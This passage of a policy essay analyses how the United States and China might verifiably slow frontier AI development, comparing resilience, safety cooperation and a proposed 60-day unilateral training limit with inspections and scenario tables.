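His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines that promise with better intelligence about AI, continued investment and, above all, a society that can withstand attacks and accidents. His "restraint" does not include developing AI more slowly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend a more resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons. They say their strategy neither aims to win the race nor restricts its pace. Both works come from RAND, an American research organisation, as does Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), which makes resilience and risk management core parts of a competitive strategy.

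Resilience works even if China never responds. It also suits a world in which, as Mazarr expects, superintelligence arrives through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. AI acceleration is the main reason to doubt this. In Gan's model, the second half of the improvement from automated engineering to superhuman science takes only about three months. Power grids and hospitals can't strengthen their defences that quickly, so the work would have to start well before then.

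A government could combine resilience with an opening step. If American networks could withstand attacks from a more advanced rival, a temporary Chinese lead would do less harm, and Washington could wait longer for a response. A promise not to attack Chinese data centres would also be a step in another field, as Osgood recommended. But as part of his plan, Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them, which would make it much harder for China to check that an American training run had stopped.

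### Safety cooperation without a slowdown

Several writers thought that the United States and China should cooperate on accidents and misuse and leave the pace of AI development alone. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argued that the United States can benefit from such cooperation without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. An AI-enabled cyber incident could spread through shared software and third countries, so both governments want to contain it early. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026), Campbell also thought a broad agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

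Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, made a tougher version of this argument in May in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. He wants a "competition floor" above which the United States would accelerate as hard as it could and tighten export controls, and below which the two countries would coordinate on weaponisation and runaway AI. Beall had just met Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors in China, who complained about export controls and limits on renting chips, then asked to discuss managing risk instead of competition. He took this as proof that pressure was working, and he thinks the first official AI talks, in 2024, produced nothing because Washington had no leverage.

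The complaints show that the controls hurt, but not that China would slow its AI development to get them lifted, and Beall was not asking it to. When Beall mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had eventually coordinated over nuclear weapons, one of his hosts replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," which is a reason to be cautious about Cold War comparisons.

Safety cooperation is the easiest of these approaches to begin, and the September summit had already provided a channel for it. But it does not address acceleration. Two governments could report every incident promptly and still have too little time to learn from one before the next generation of models arrived. Safety cooperation is better seen as a complement to restraint, since officials who already discuss accidents can also discuss whether a limit is working.

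### Why a freeze favours the leader

If both countries stopped improving their AI for a year, China would still be about six months behind, and the United States would still have several times as much computing power. Goldstein and Salib's point about second place therefore applies to any agreement that stops both sides where they stand.

An American negotiator could answer that a freeze should be compared with an open race, not with equality. If AI acceleration turns a small lead into a large one, a freeze keeps the follower from falling further behind. This argument holds only if the acceleration is strong. A Chinese official who expected steady progress, or expected Chinese chips to improve quickly, would see only an American attempt to preserve a lead. The length of the freeze also matters, since an indefinite pause might keep the follower permanently in second place but a 60-day limit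 cannot.

The leader could also compensate the follower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a scenario in which the United States owns about 80% of the world's AI chips and has a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Nearly all the monitoring applies to the United States, because China has few chips. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic gains.

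Washington would be unlikely to accept such a one-sided arrangement except under extreme pressure, but some of its terms could be useful in a milder deal. In the earlier example, Beijing needed 80% trust if mutual restraint was worth 3.5 points to it, and 67% if it was worth 4. Adding access to older American models would lower the required trust from 80% to 67% if that access was worth just half a point to Beijing.

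A follower has less to hold back, but it can still offer things the leader wants. China could let inspectors count the chips at a large data centre, or declare its sites. It could also delay publishing the weights of its next strong model, which are the files anyone would need to run it. Everyone could see whether China kept this promise, and it could still publish the weights later. The delay would be a real sacrifice because, according to Mazarr, Chinese experts value open models as a way to gain influence over AI worldwide. But it would not slow research inside the laboratory, so Washington would need to decide whether it was enough.

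### Opposition at home and progress elsewhere

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Most supporters of each party thought it was too fast. However, a voter who wants AI to slow down could still object if the United States stops first and China gives little in return.

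Leicht said in mid-September that Trump had shown no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. The Democrats have since won the midterm elections, amid what Rhodium Group calls a growing backlash against data centres, so the next Congress may be more willing. Leicht also warned that the country would face almost as much risk as before if even one major developer refused to take part. The opening step therefore has to bind every American laboratory. It is easier to defend to laboratories that object if it is short and has a fixed end.

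Other countries could keep advancing during an American limit, as France and China did outside the test ban treaty. This is a smaller problem for now because every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and the nearest followers are Chinese. Third countries matter more as places to put chips. If the limit covered only American soil, a company could move its training run to a data centre abroad, and Beijing would notice the loophole. Washington should apply the limit to its companies wherever they operate. It could also copy Kennedy's condition about "other states" and reserve the right to resume if any other country came within a stated distance of the frontier.

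### A sequence for a leader with twelve months

The following sequence is an illustration, not a forecast or a tested plan. It assumes Gan's central case, in which the leader could halt for 12 months before the follower caught up.

American officials brief their Chinese counterparts privately a few days before the announcement. The president then publishes the evidence that AI acceleration is dangerous, the terms of the limit, a list of acceptable answers and the date on which American work will resume. The limit begins two weeks later, so that officials in Beijing have time to argue for a reply.

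The opening step puts one large training run on hold for 60 days at a named site, with the chips switched off and inspectors from a third country present. During that time, no American laboratory may use a new frontier model for AI research.

China could answer by postponing a comparable run and letting inspectors verify the delay, by admitting inspectors to one of its largest data centres, or by holding back the weights of its next frontier model for 60 days. A counterproposal, or an offer to send experts to discuss verification, would count as a partial answer. Neither a general statement in favour of human control nor a promise that nobody could check would count.

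In the second step, if China gives a full answer, both countries stop all large training runs for 90 days. Inspectors report after the first 30 days.

The table shows how many of the 12 months each branch would use. Nobody knows how much the opening step would slow American AI, so one column covers the case where it stops all progress and the other covers the case where it halves the pace. The second step counts as a complete halt in both columns.

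| What Beijing does | What Washington does | Months used if the opening step stops all progress | Months used if it halves the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Resumes after 60 days | 2 | 1 |
| Gives a partial answer, then nothing more | Extends the step by 30 days, then resumes | 3 | 1.5 |
| Answers and keeps to the second step | Completes the 90 days | About 3 | About 2 |
| Answers but cheats, and inspectors find out after 30 days | Takes another month to resume | 4 | 3 |
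| Answers but cheats undetected | Resumes after the 90 days | 5 | 4 |

The honest exchange uses up less of the lead over China than its length suggests, because China isn't catching up during the second step. It still uses up nearly a month of that lead, because growing computing power would let China catch up faster if it later broke the agreement.

In the worst case, undetected cheating would leave the leader seven months ahead. In Gan's example, a longer mutual pause is worth monitoring only if the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up, so a second step of 90 days is about as long as this leader could risk. It should be shorter if American laboratories would need several weeks to restart.

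The sequence is much less safe for a leader with a smaller margin. In the pessimistic case considered earlier, the catch-up time would be only 5.5 months. It would fall to 3.5 months if the rival did not answer, and to about two weeks if the rival cheated undetected. Such a leader could take the first step but would need much better verification before taking the second.

### Silence, refusal and exploitation

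Osgood would have objected to stopping after one unanswered step. The leader can follow his rule about persistence by repeating the step later instead of prolonging it. In the example, the catch-up time would be 10 months after a complete 60-day halt, and six months of work at full speed would bring it back to about 11. A second 60-day halt would reduce it to about nine, which still leaves enough for a mutual pause. If the follower relied more on its own research, the leader would recover less and might not have enough of a lead for a second halt.

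If China has not answered by the announced date, the United States should lift its limit but leave the offer open, because silence may only mean that officials in Beijing have not agreed on a reply. It could promise to restore the limit within a week of any acceptable answer. China would then gain little by waiting for the deadline, because American restraint would return only when China gave something in exchange.

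A public denunciation is no reason to end the restraint early, because the rival's foreign ministry might call the offer fearmongering or containment and still let its experts study the terms. A counteroffer deserves more effort, even if it comes with a refusal, as Reagan's proposal for joint work on verification did in the 1980s.

If China exploited the limit, for example by rushing into a much larger training run to overtake the Americans, Washington should be able to lift it immediately. It would have to say so in the announcement and describe the evidence it would require. Ordinary Chinese progress should not count as exploitation, or Beijing could reasonably say that the United States had set a condition it knew China would break.

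The trade truce now runs to about 10 January 2027. If Washington announced a 60-day step in mid-December, the truce would expire before the step ended, and any new tariffs could look like punishment for China's silence. Washington could avoid this by renewing the truce first or by saying that the tariffs were separate from the offer.

### What it costs to let an offer lapse

Patell and Guest discuss audience costs, which are the damage to a leader's reputation from breaking a promise. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments can penalize the United States in later dealings, but only if it still needs something from them. Beijing therefore can't rely on American public opinion to keep the limit in place for 60 days.

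Because the United States would lose little by breaking its promise, Beijing can learn something about its sincerity if it keeps it. To use invented figures, suppose a sincere government would keep its limit until the announced date 90% of the time, and an insincere one would do so 50% of the time. If Beijing was initially 82% confident that the United States was sincere, its confidence would rise to about 89% after the United States kept the limit until that date, even if China had not responded. An early withdrawal would reduce that confidence to about 48%. On these figures, letting the offer lapse on schedule would make the next one more believable, while abandoning it early would undo most of what it had achieved.

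Beijing might also learn that it can ignore an offer without penalty, and wait for better terms next time. Advocates of pressure would see this as the main drawback of a lapsed offer. Repeating the same step without enlarging it would reduce the problem, because Beijing could not obtain a bigger concession by holding out.

The greater damage might be in Washington. An unanswered offer on AI would give opponents of restraint an example to cite for years, as the Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961 did, and the officials who had supported the offer would lose influence. *Coercive Cooperation* suggests that a state that rejects mutual security it knows is feasible may be revealing hostile intent. American hawks would probably say the same of China, although Beijing might have refused only because it did not want to stay second.

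If the offer ends as announced, relations between the governments would probably be no worse than if Washington had never made it. The risk is higher if the president presents the offer as a test of China's good faith, because he would then have to treat silence as a failure. He could instead describe it as a 60-day delay that the United States wanted for its own safety work and would extend if China joined. American laboratories would then get safety work done during the delay even if China did not answer.
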